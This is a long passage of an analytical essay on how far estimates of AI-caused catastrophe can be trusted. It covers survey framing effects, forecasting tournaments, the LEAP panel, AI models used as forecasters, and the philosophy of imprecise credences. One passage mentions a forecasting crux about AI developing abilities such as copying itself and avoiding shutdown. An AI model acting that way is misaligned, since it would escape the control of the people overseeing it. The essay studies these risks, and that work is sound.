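Judgements about rare events are sensitive to how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the percentage probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. A follow-up survey first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. According to titotal, people were anchoring on the first numbers that came to mind, and at least one set of answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The respondents were not experts, so the result mostly counts against surveys of the public.

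A guess about an ordinary quantity also has limits that a guess about the probability of extinction lacks. Someone who knows nothing about Tanzania can still rule out a population of 500 or 20 billion. A probability has no comparable lower limit, so an estimate of one can be wrong by a factor of a million. Groups can also converge on a number for bad reasons. If a prominent researcher says 5%, others may adopt that figure until it looks like the moderate position, and the same would have happened with 0.1% if the researcher had said that instead.

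People may also pick a high number out of modesty. In an example from titotal, a man who knows little about volcanoes thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. He has confused not knowing the probability with knowing that it isn't tiny. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, so the example can't show that a 5% p(doom) is too high, only that modesty is a poor reason for choosing it. Other biases lower the estimates, such as assuming that the future will resemble the present. The numbers, titotal concludes, are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

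In a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Aryeh Englander asked whether uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident of that. A bad argument for 10% doesn't support an estimate of 0.01% or a policy of inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander would like those policies to help if the risk is high as well.

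### Reasons a government can defend in public

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, because they think a government that acts on a forecast owes its citizens an explanation. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On their view, a government that restricted open releases of AI models would be asking the companies and users who benefit from them to make a sacrifice because of a speculative danger.

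They repeated in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". They added that the other inputs to a cost-benefit calculation are just as doubtful, because nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost through restrictions or the harm of violating a liberal principle. In May 2026 they returned to the question in the Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They accept there that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they want a stronger justification when a government restricts companies before any harm has occurred, especially if the government could instead prepare society to withstand the harm.

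The principle requires reasons, which need not be numbers. A government could publish the arguments and test results that persuaded it and let people judge those. Who is imposing on whom is also less clear than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Reasonable people reject the belief that the danger is negligible, and a company that builds superintelligence exposes them to it anyway. Liberal governments routinely restrict activities that endanger other people, but they usually have better evidence of harm than anyone has about extinction from AI. The dispute is therefore about how much evidence is enough when waiting for more could be fatal.

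### Policies that don't need an agreed probability

Another common reply is that every policy choice implies a rough probability, even if nobody states it. Suppose a policy costs C, a catastrophe would cost L, and the policy removes a fraction f of the risk. If it has no other effects, it is worth adopting when the probability of catastrophe is above

C / (f × L).

The figures in this table are invented.

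| Policy | Cost, as a share of the catastrophe's | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to the largest training runs | 1% | 50% | 2% |
| Licences for the most capable models | 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Compulsory incident reports | 0.001% | 2% | 0.05% |
| Better computer security for hospitals | pays for itself | 1% | no minimum |

A government that accepts the first row and still refuses a halt is acting as if the probability is below 2%. It doesn't need to decide between 0.1% and 1%, because it would refuse in either case. A refusal doesn't always imply an upper limit, though. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting who can build powerful AI would increase the danger by making everyone depend on a few companies and their defences. If they are right, f is negative for such policies and no probability would justify them.

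The reply fails completely for the last row, since the policy is worth having even if AI never threatens anyone. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists several measures of this kind, including early warning systems and protections for whistleblowers. Research on the risk costs little enough to be worthwhile over a very wide range of probabilities. Gowers agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, because the stakes are high and he doesn't know how worried he ought to be.

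Some policy choices still depend on a probability. The same essay discusses measures, such as encouraging open releases of models, that would help if AI turns out to be a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. It recommends pursuing them cautiously for now and being ready to change course. If the harm in the bad case would be 99 times as large as the benefit in the good case, the measures are worthwhile only if the bad case has a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give probabilities and say they are describing the median outcome, but people who agree on the median outcome can still disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are.

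### What people hear

The charge that the numbers mislead people doesn't depend on how reliable the numbers are. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but objects to announcing them. When Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, says "10%", most people assume that it is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed human extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting it. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID, by contrast, had earlier outbreaks to study. Hubinger's expertise in alignment is relevant, but it doesn't cover how governments, infrastructure and other complex systems fail.

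Almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane or a drug, as Axios points out, so people find the figure alarming. They may be right to. Thin evidence for a 10% credence doesn't make the credence any lower, and if Hubinger's 10% is reasonable, the risk is intolerable by the standards of aviation.

A better example of a misleading number comes from Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They complain that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears, and they would rather "cut the charade of quantification". Gold also wants people to give warnings without made-up probabilities.

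Using words instead of numbers would remove the false precision, but it would also hide disagreement. If Khan had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have known that she still saw a 15% chance of catastrophe. Elsewhere in their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor offer a better remedy by asking forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind each forecast. A reader who knows that a 10% estimate is one researcher's judgement, and what it is based on, is much less likely to mistake it for a measurement.

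Harford asks what these forecasts are meant to achieve. People make predictions as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to help somebody decide. Even an accurate forecast may not help. Harford retells a story about planners at a maker of mainframe computers, who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. Even if their figures had been exactly right, the planners could still have been surprised by laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a minister who learned that the right p(doom) was 7% still wouldn't know what form the catastrophe would take or which laws would make it less likely.

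## What forecasting studies show about these estimates

Most of the figures quoted so far came from individuals, each with their own idea of the outcome and the deadline. Since 2022, researchers have also asked large groups of people, and more recently AI systems, the same question with one definition of the outcome and one deadline. The typical answers are usually lower than the numbers in the news, but people in the same study often disagree by a factor of ten or more.

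### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), it had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters (people with a strong record on short-range forecasting questions) and 80 experts. They forecast alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The median among the 29 AI experts who answered was 3%, about eight times as high. For the same outcome by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% (one in a million) and the experts' was 0.02%, 200 times as high.

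Both groups thought AI was much more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to kill nearly everyone. Some teams argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them.

The two groups' estimates were closer on questions with a long historical record. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of natural plagues, where past centuries suggest a probability of about 20% by 2100 before any allowance for modern medicine. The experts' estimate was still higher, but at 8% it was only twice the superforecasters' 4%.

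When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters had given low estimates of AI risk.

### An attempt to bring the two sides together

In April and May 2023, the Institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

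At the start, the sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100 was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, reports that many participants did not attribute their change of mind to the arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. The organisers picked people because they disagreed, so readers can't infer from the size of the gap how common either view is.

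Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments for the danger but would take a demonstration seriously. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress produced no such finding. But by participants' own numbers, one of the top cruxes would narrow the gap between the two groups by only about 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points, or 5%.

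That figure looks so small partly because it measures the gap in percentage points. A sceptic who moved from 0.1% to 1% would have multiplied their estimate by ten but closed less than one point of a gap of almost 25. Measured in ratios, the same move would cover about two fifths of the distance, since getting from 0.1% to 25% takes 2.4 tenfold steps. A crux could therefore change a sceptic's estimate by a large factor and barely affect the Institute's figure.

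The two sides agreed more about the distant future. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But they differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median answers of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. Much of their disagreement about 2100 is therefore about how soon AI will bring about such changes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Both groups faced the frequentist's problem of choosing which past cases to count, and they didn't resolve it in eight weeks of discussion.

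### Estimates from 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, the Institute's ongoing monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the general public. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, and forecasters answered for each. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

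In September the Institute added the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a set of forecasts by AI systems. Each week, four leading models search the web and submit probabilities with a short explanation, and the Institute publishes the median. The table compares the first published medians with the median forecasts of the human panels.

| Who forecast that AI would kill over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
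|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The medians for 2050 are all below Hubinger's 10%, but a median doesn't show the extremes, so some panellists may well agree with him.

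The experts' medians were lower in 2026 than in 2022, although AI had advanced very quickly in between. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups were different. The 2022 figures come from 30 AI experts who volunteered for a long tournament about existential risk, whereas LEAP launched with 339 experts and includes economists and policy specialists. Detecting a change of mind requires following the same people over time, which LEAP's monthly surveys should eventually make possible.

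The slow and rapid rows would be more useful with a probability for each scenario. In 2025 the Institute reported that the average expert gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* called this summary inaccurate. The survey had asked respondents to predict how many panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for reality. Someone who was 70% sure of a moderate outcome might predict that nearly all panellists would choose it, so the percentages may not be probabilities.

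In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the lowest probability of a catastrophe by 2050 (1.5%) of the four AI models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the highest (7.5%). The median of the four forecasts implies that the other two were each between 4.5% and 7.5%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because two companies built all four models and the models can read the same web pages. The Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) presents automated forecasting as a "supplement to human elicitation" and calls the models' forecasts for different policies preliminary.

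There is direct evidence that language models repeat what people have published. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 241 models asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. If the models learned their figure from surveys of experts, averaging it with those surveys counts the same experts twice.

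In Kauk's study, more expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This could be because more capable models are better at identifying dangers. But letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate, which is odd if the higher estimates come from better reasoning.

The 1,321 researchers' median answer was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. Someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right should adopt the mean, because an overall credence is an average of the possible answers, weighted by how likely each is to be right. Nearly every figure in the table is a median, so a reader who trusted all the panellists equally would probably get higher numbers.

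### A survey that found 20% by 2030

The expert survey that Scribner charted, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seems to contradict all of this. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the group's answers and anonymous comments and could revise their own answers, a process known as the Delphi method. Assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years. They gave at least a 10% chance for 18 of the 24 kinds of risk in the survey.

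Most of the difference from LEAP's 0.3% probably comes from the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it involved over a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. A wave of cyberattacks that cost over $100 billion would therefore count even if it killed no one.

LEAP used the same financial threshold when it asked experts how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a probability of 62% by 2050 and 25% by 2031. The 25% may assume that the event happens by 2050, as the panel's figure for 2035 does. If so, the overall probability by 2031 is about 16%, which is close to the Delphi experts' estimate, and the two panels may hardly disagree.

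Other features of the study also push its numbers up. It reports averages, which a few high answers can raise. Its experts specialise in AI risk, some nominated themselves, and they rated only risks in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. They also warn against combining the 18 risks. If each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but the same event could easily count under several headings.

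The experts also gave estimates for a world in which companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. Each expert had to imagine what those efforts would be, so the drop is weak evidence about any particular policy, but it suggests they think the outcome depends heavily on what people do.

### Ways to check a forecast before its deadline

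Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring for its questions about years after 2030. Forecasters gave their own probabilities and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and the closest predictions scored best. The hope is that if everyone else is trying to be accurate, working out the right answer is a good way to predict their answers.

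Forecasters with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the experts, though that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar notes some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, which would be a reason to trust the lower figures.

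The superforecasters' higher reciprocal scores may also reflect their familiarity with one another's views. They and the experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers, and the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another's. They are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years. A forecaster who privately believes 8% but correctly predicts that the superforecasters will say about 0.4% gets an excellent score whether or not 8% is right. Reciprocal scoring measures how well someone predicts other forecasters' answers, so it can't detect a mistake they all share.

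Researchers can also check whether a person's answers are consistent. Extinction can't be more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, and an overall estimate has to lie between the estimates for the best and worst scenarios. The medians in the table meet both conditions. The public's answers on extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the wording changed, so they are clearly inconsistent.

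A harder test is to calculate an overall estimate from smaller ones and compare it with the forecaster's direct answer. In comments that Samotsvety (2024) published, one forecaster put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at about 0.4. They gave a 0.7 chance that AI would cause a million deaths if superintelligence came, and 0.2 if it didn't. This implies an overall probability of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. If the forecaster's direct answer had been 10%, either that answer or at least one of the three smaller estimates would have had to change.

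Repeating a question shows how stable the answers are, though stable and consistent answers can still be badly wrong. One comment in the Samotsvety document reads "I oscillate a bunch between 0.2% and 20%" and suggests taking the geometric mean, which would be 2%. The ordinary average of the two extremes is about 10%, so the choice of averaging method alone changes the estimate fivefold. Language models' answers also vary. In Kauk's data, chance differences between runs accounted for almost half of the variation in single answers, which is why he averaged five runs.

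Of these methods, only scoring near-term questions compares forecasts with events. Most of the cruxes from the 2023 project resolve in 2030, and we can then see which side had predicted AI's development more accurately up to that point. The Institute doesn't say how much that result should change anyone's forecast for 2100.

The wording of a question can also make an event useless for scoring forecasts. LEAP asked whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

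### The record on AI progress

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament did badly on one question that has since resolved, whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, but AI systems reached gold standard in July 2025.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, reviewed a wider set of forecasts in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd himself had predicted faster progress than most, but he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

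Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

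Company leaders made the most accurate predictions. According to Todd, they were only a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

These misses may not be separate pieces of evidence. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, and that his forecasts often fell halfway between the older trend and the faster one. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. If other forecasters made the same mistake, it would have caused errors in their forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue at the same time, and the record would mostly show that they misjudged one change of pace. Whether they should now adjust for a similar error in advance depends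 on whether they have already done so.

### From capability to catastrophe

People who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated the danger, and the forecasters' conditional estimates give a rough idea of how much difference the error makes. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or were transforming the world as profoundly. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. LEAP's experts gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 overall and 5% if progress is rapid.

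*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

In these three studies, moving to a world with more capable AI multiplies the risk by 2.5 to 5. This is a large correction, but too small to raise 0.225% to 25%. An AI that solves a Millennium Prize problem is already more than a capable assistant, so LEAP's slow scenario now deserves little weight. Someone who dropped that scenario and accepted the panel's other figures would move up from 2%, but would stay below 5% unless they were certain of rapid progress.

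The conditional estimates could themselves be too low. People who failed to foresee how quickly AI would improve may also fail to foresee what more advanced AI could do. A reader can allow for this by giving more weight to whoever forecast better. Suppose a reader in 2022 trusted the superforecasters and the AI experts equally, and so averaged their extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3% to about 1.7%. The experts had given the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had, so Bayes' rule would raise the reader's trust in the experts from 50% to 79%, and the weighted average to about 2.4%.

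Even that small increase is generous, because it is justified only if people who are better at predicting olympiad medals are equally better at predicting extinction. The same reasoning would give the most trust to company leaders such as Amodei, whose figure is 25%. Their good record is in predicting what AI would be able to do, and whether AI kills a tenth of humanity also depends on what goals the systems have, how hard it is to kill people on that scale, and how governments and companies respond to early warnings.

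Some evidence suggests that skill at one kind of question doesn't carry over to the others. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. The scenario's technical predictions mostly came true, including chatbots that became agents and the rough size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. Nardo argues that these fields increasingly determine how AI will turn out, and that extrapolating trends is a poor way to predict them.

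The sceptics in the 2023 project also show that someone can expect very capable AI and still think catastrophe unlikely. They gave a 90% chance to powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.12% chance to an existential catastrophe. Correcting an error about speed would change their estimate more than correcting an error about what AI can eventually do. If AI becomes the main force in the world in 2050 rather than 2450, much of the danger they spread over a thousand years would fall in this century.

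### AI systems as forecasters

The Institute trusts AIRO mainly because AI systems have become very good at ordinary forecasting. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in July 2026 they matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's own test, in that the difference between them was not statistically significant. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat top humans both on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest.

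According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of things like armed conflicts and share prices. These questions resolve fairly soon and resemble many earlier ones, so a system can learn from its mistakes. It can't learn that way when forecasting a catastrophe by 2050, and nobody has shown that superforecasters are good at questions like that either. Matching superforecasters on ForecastBench therefore does little to support the 6%.

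Alexander also doubts that the skill carries over fully to conditional questions, which matter most for policy. About a year ago, the Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

Questions about causes are even harder to answer. AIRO's models give a higher probability of catastrophe by 2030 if AI scores higher on a general index of capability next March. But high scores might also be a sign of fierce competition or weak regulation, which could raise the risk by themselves. So a government can't use these forecasts to work out how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk.

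The Institute plans to study this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times, so they can measure the effect of the change and compare it with an AI system's forecast. This could show how much less accurate the systems are on causal questions than on ordinary ones, if the difference is similar in the game and in the real world.

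AI systems, like people, have also underestimated AI progress. Over the summer, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. If AIRO's models still underestimate the speed of progress, their own conditional forecasts imply that their risk estimates are too low, but only slightly. If the capability index reached the 75th percentile of each model's forecast, the risk estimate for 2030 would be 1.42 times as high, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

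## A single number, a range, or separate measures of evidence and ignorance

Most forecasters in these studies gave a single number, which doesn't show how much they know. One way to show this is to give a probability for each possible level of risk.

### Probabilities of probabilities

Suppose someone thinks superintelligence is equally likely to prove easy or hard to control, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% if it is easy and 19% if it is hard. Their credence in catastrophe is the weighted average:

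0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.10.

Someone who is unsure of the risk, but whose estimates average 10%, would value a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe at $10 if they could collect the winnings. Someone certain that the risk is 10% would value it the same, so the spread around the average makes no difference to a single bet.

The spread does matter if this person can learn more before acting. The invented halt to the largest training runs causes 1% of the loss that a catastrophe would cause, and it halves the risk. If control is hard, the halt prevents an expected 9.5% of the catastrophe's loss, for a net gain of 8.5%. If control is easy, it prevents only 0.5%, for a net loss of 0.5%. Ordering the halt without knowing which is true gains 4% on average, while finding out first and halting only in the hard case gains 4.25%. Research that settled the question would therefore be worth up to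 0.25% of the catastrophe's loss to this person, but nothing to someone certain that the risk is 10%.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 entry in a Future Fund essay contest, makes the stronger claim that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude. Its author asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six steps leading to catastrophe, given the steps before it. The steps came from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Multiplying the group's average answers gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe once someone has invented human-level AI.

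The author then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying six answers, one drawn at random from the respondents for each step. More than half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or higher. Low results are common because a single low answer makes the whole product low. For example, if four answers are 60% and one is 10%, their product is 1.3%, and the sixth answer can't raise it because no answer can exceed 100%. The essay's headline estimate is 1.6%, the geometric mean of the simulation results.

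That 1.6% is too low to be the credence of anyone who takes the simulations at face value. The 5% of cases with a risk of at least 50% add at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% to the average, and the average of all the simulations is just under 10%. The essay borrows an example from Scott Alexander in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, which is badly wrong either way. But if the coin determines whether humanity faces a 3% or a 33% chance of extinction, the average of 18% is the overall chance of extinction.

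It is also doubtful that the simulations show which worlds we might live in, because they measure how much the respondents disagree. If all 42 people had answered 50% to a question, the simulations would show no spread for that step, even if each person thought the step was either nearly certain or nearly impossible and didn't know which. The essay describes the method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", since it picks the answers for each step independently. The essay's practical advice is more convincing. It recommends that funders plan separately for a high-risk and a low-risk world and spend much more on finding out which one we are in, and the example of the halt supports this.

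### Ranges without weights

Some philosophers think that someone who can't say how likely control is to be easy need not invent weights for an average. They instead represent the person's beliefs by a set of probabilities, called an imprecise credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has exact credences and revises them by Bayes' rule, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on. If the members' credences in catastrophe run from 1% to 20%, the person thinks catastrophe is less likely than heads on a fair coin, but has no view on whether it is less likely than a six on a fair die.

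James Joyce, who proved the accuracy theorem for credences, defends ranges by separating the balance of evidence from its weight. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, and another, of unknown bias, has never been tossed. With a single number, the credence in heads is 50% for both coins, but with a range it can be exactly 50% for the first and everything from 0 to 100% for the second. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) quotes Joyce calling imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

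Defenders of single numbers reply that they can distinguish the coins too. One more toss would barely change a credence about the first coin but could greatly change a credence about the second, so the first credence is more resilient. They are right, but this difference doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the first coin.

Daniel Ellsberg's urn gives a sharper example of that preference. The urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If r, b and y are their probabilities for the three colours, the first choice implies r > b. The second implies b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r, so no single set of probabilities fits both choices.

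A range fits these choices. Suppose the probability of blue runs from 0 to 2/3, and people judge each bet by the least favourable probability in that range. Red then beats blue by 1/3 to 0, and "blue or yellow" beats "red or yellow" by 2/3 to 1/3. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest another explanation, that people are applying a habit from ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet may have rigged it.

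Ranges are also hard to grade. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses a theorem that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for ranges, so they have no equivalent of the Brier score for single credences.

### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks ranges lead to bad decisions. Suppose someone's credence in rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. They care only about money, and they know somebody will offer them Bet A and, immediately afterwards, Bet B.

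| | If it rains | If it doesn't | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

A person with a single credence never refuses both bets, because A is a good bet at any credence below 60% and B is a good bet at any credence above 40%. When a person has a range of credences, the committee is split on each bet, so it seems that the person may refuse A, then refuse B, and give up a guaranteed $5. A ministry could similarly reject a safety rule because the risk from AI could be tiny, and then reject a profitable use of AI because the risk could be large, when adopting both would have left the country better off whether the risk was tiny or large.

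Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. The person could bet as if their credence were the midpoint, 45%, but valuing a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45 is as arbitrary as the single number they wanted to avoid. Refusing A could narrow their range to 60–80%, so that they accept B, but then choosing a raincoat would make someone more confident of rain. They could also plan to accept B if they refuse A. Elga replies that B has the same payoffs whether or not anyone offered A first, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

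Two years later, Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that his argument had missed a rule that works. Under this rule, a person judges each plan by its worst expected value and predicts their own later choices. If they refuse A, they will also refuse B, because B alone could have a negative expected value, and they will end up with nothing. If they accept A, they will accept B to lock in the $5. Since $5 is better than nothing, they accept both. However, the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

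Other philosophers dispute Elga's premise. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions are too strong, and Chandler shows that at least one kind of imprecise credence satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle. These replies seem to show that a person with a range can be rational. But they also show that a range doesn't determine what to do without a decision rule, and all the known rules have drawbacks.

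### When learning widens the range

In a puzzle from the philosopher Roger White, Anna knows nothing about some claim X, but her friend knows whether it is true. If X is true, the friend writes "X" on the heads side of a fair coin and "not X" on the tails side. If X is false, he writes them the other way round. He paints over the coin's own markings and tosses it, and it lands with "X" showing.

Before Anna looks, her credence in heads is exactly 50%. If she sees "X", she learns that the coin landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false. A committee member with credence x in X must therefore have credence x in heads. Since the members' credences in X cover everything from 0 to 1, so do their new credences in heads. If she sees "not X", each member's credence in heads becomes 1 − x, and the range is again 0 to 1. Anna can therefore predict that her range will widen whatever she sees.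 This is called dilation, and Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied its mathematics in 1993.

White objects that it breaks the principle that a person's expected future credence should equal their present one. If Anna knows that she will soon have no opinion about heads, it seems she shouldn't be at 50% now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that every member of the committee obeys the principle. A member with credence 0.8 in X expects its credence in heads to become 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, which averages to its present 0.5. The final range is the same after either result, but a member at 0.8 after one result would be at 0.2 after the other.

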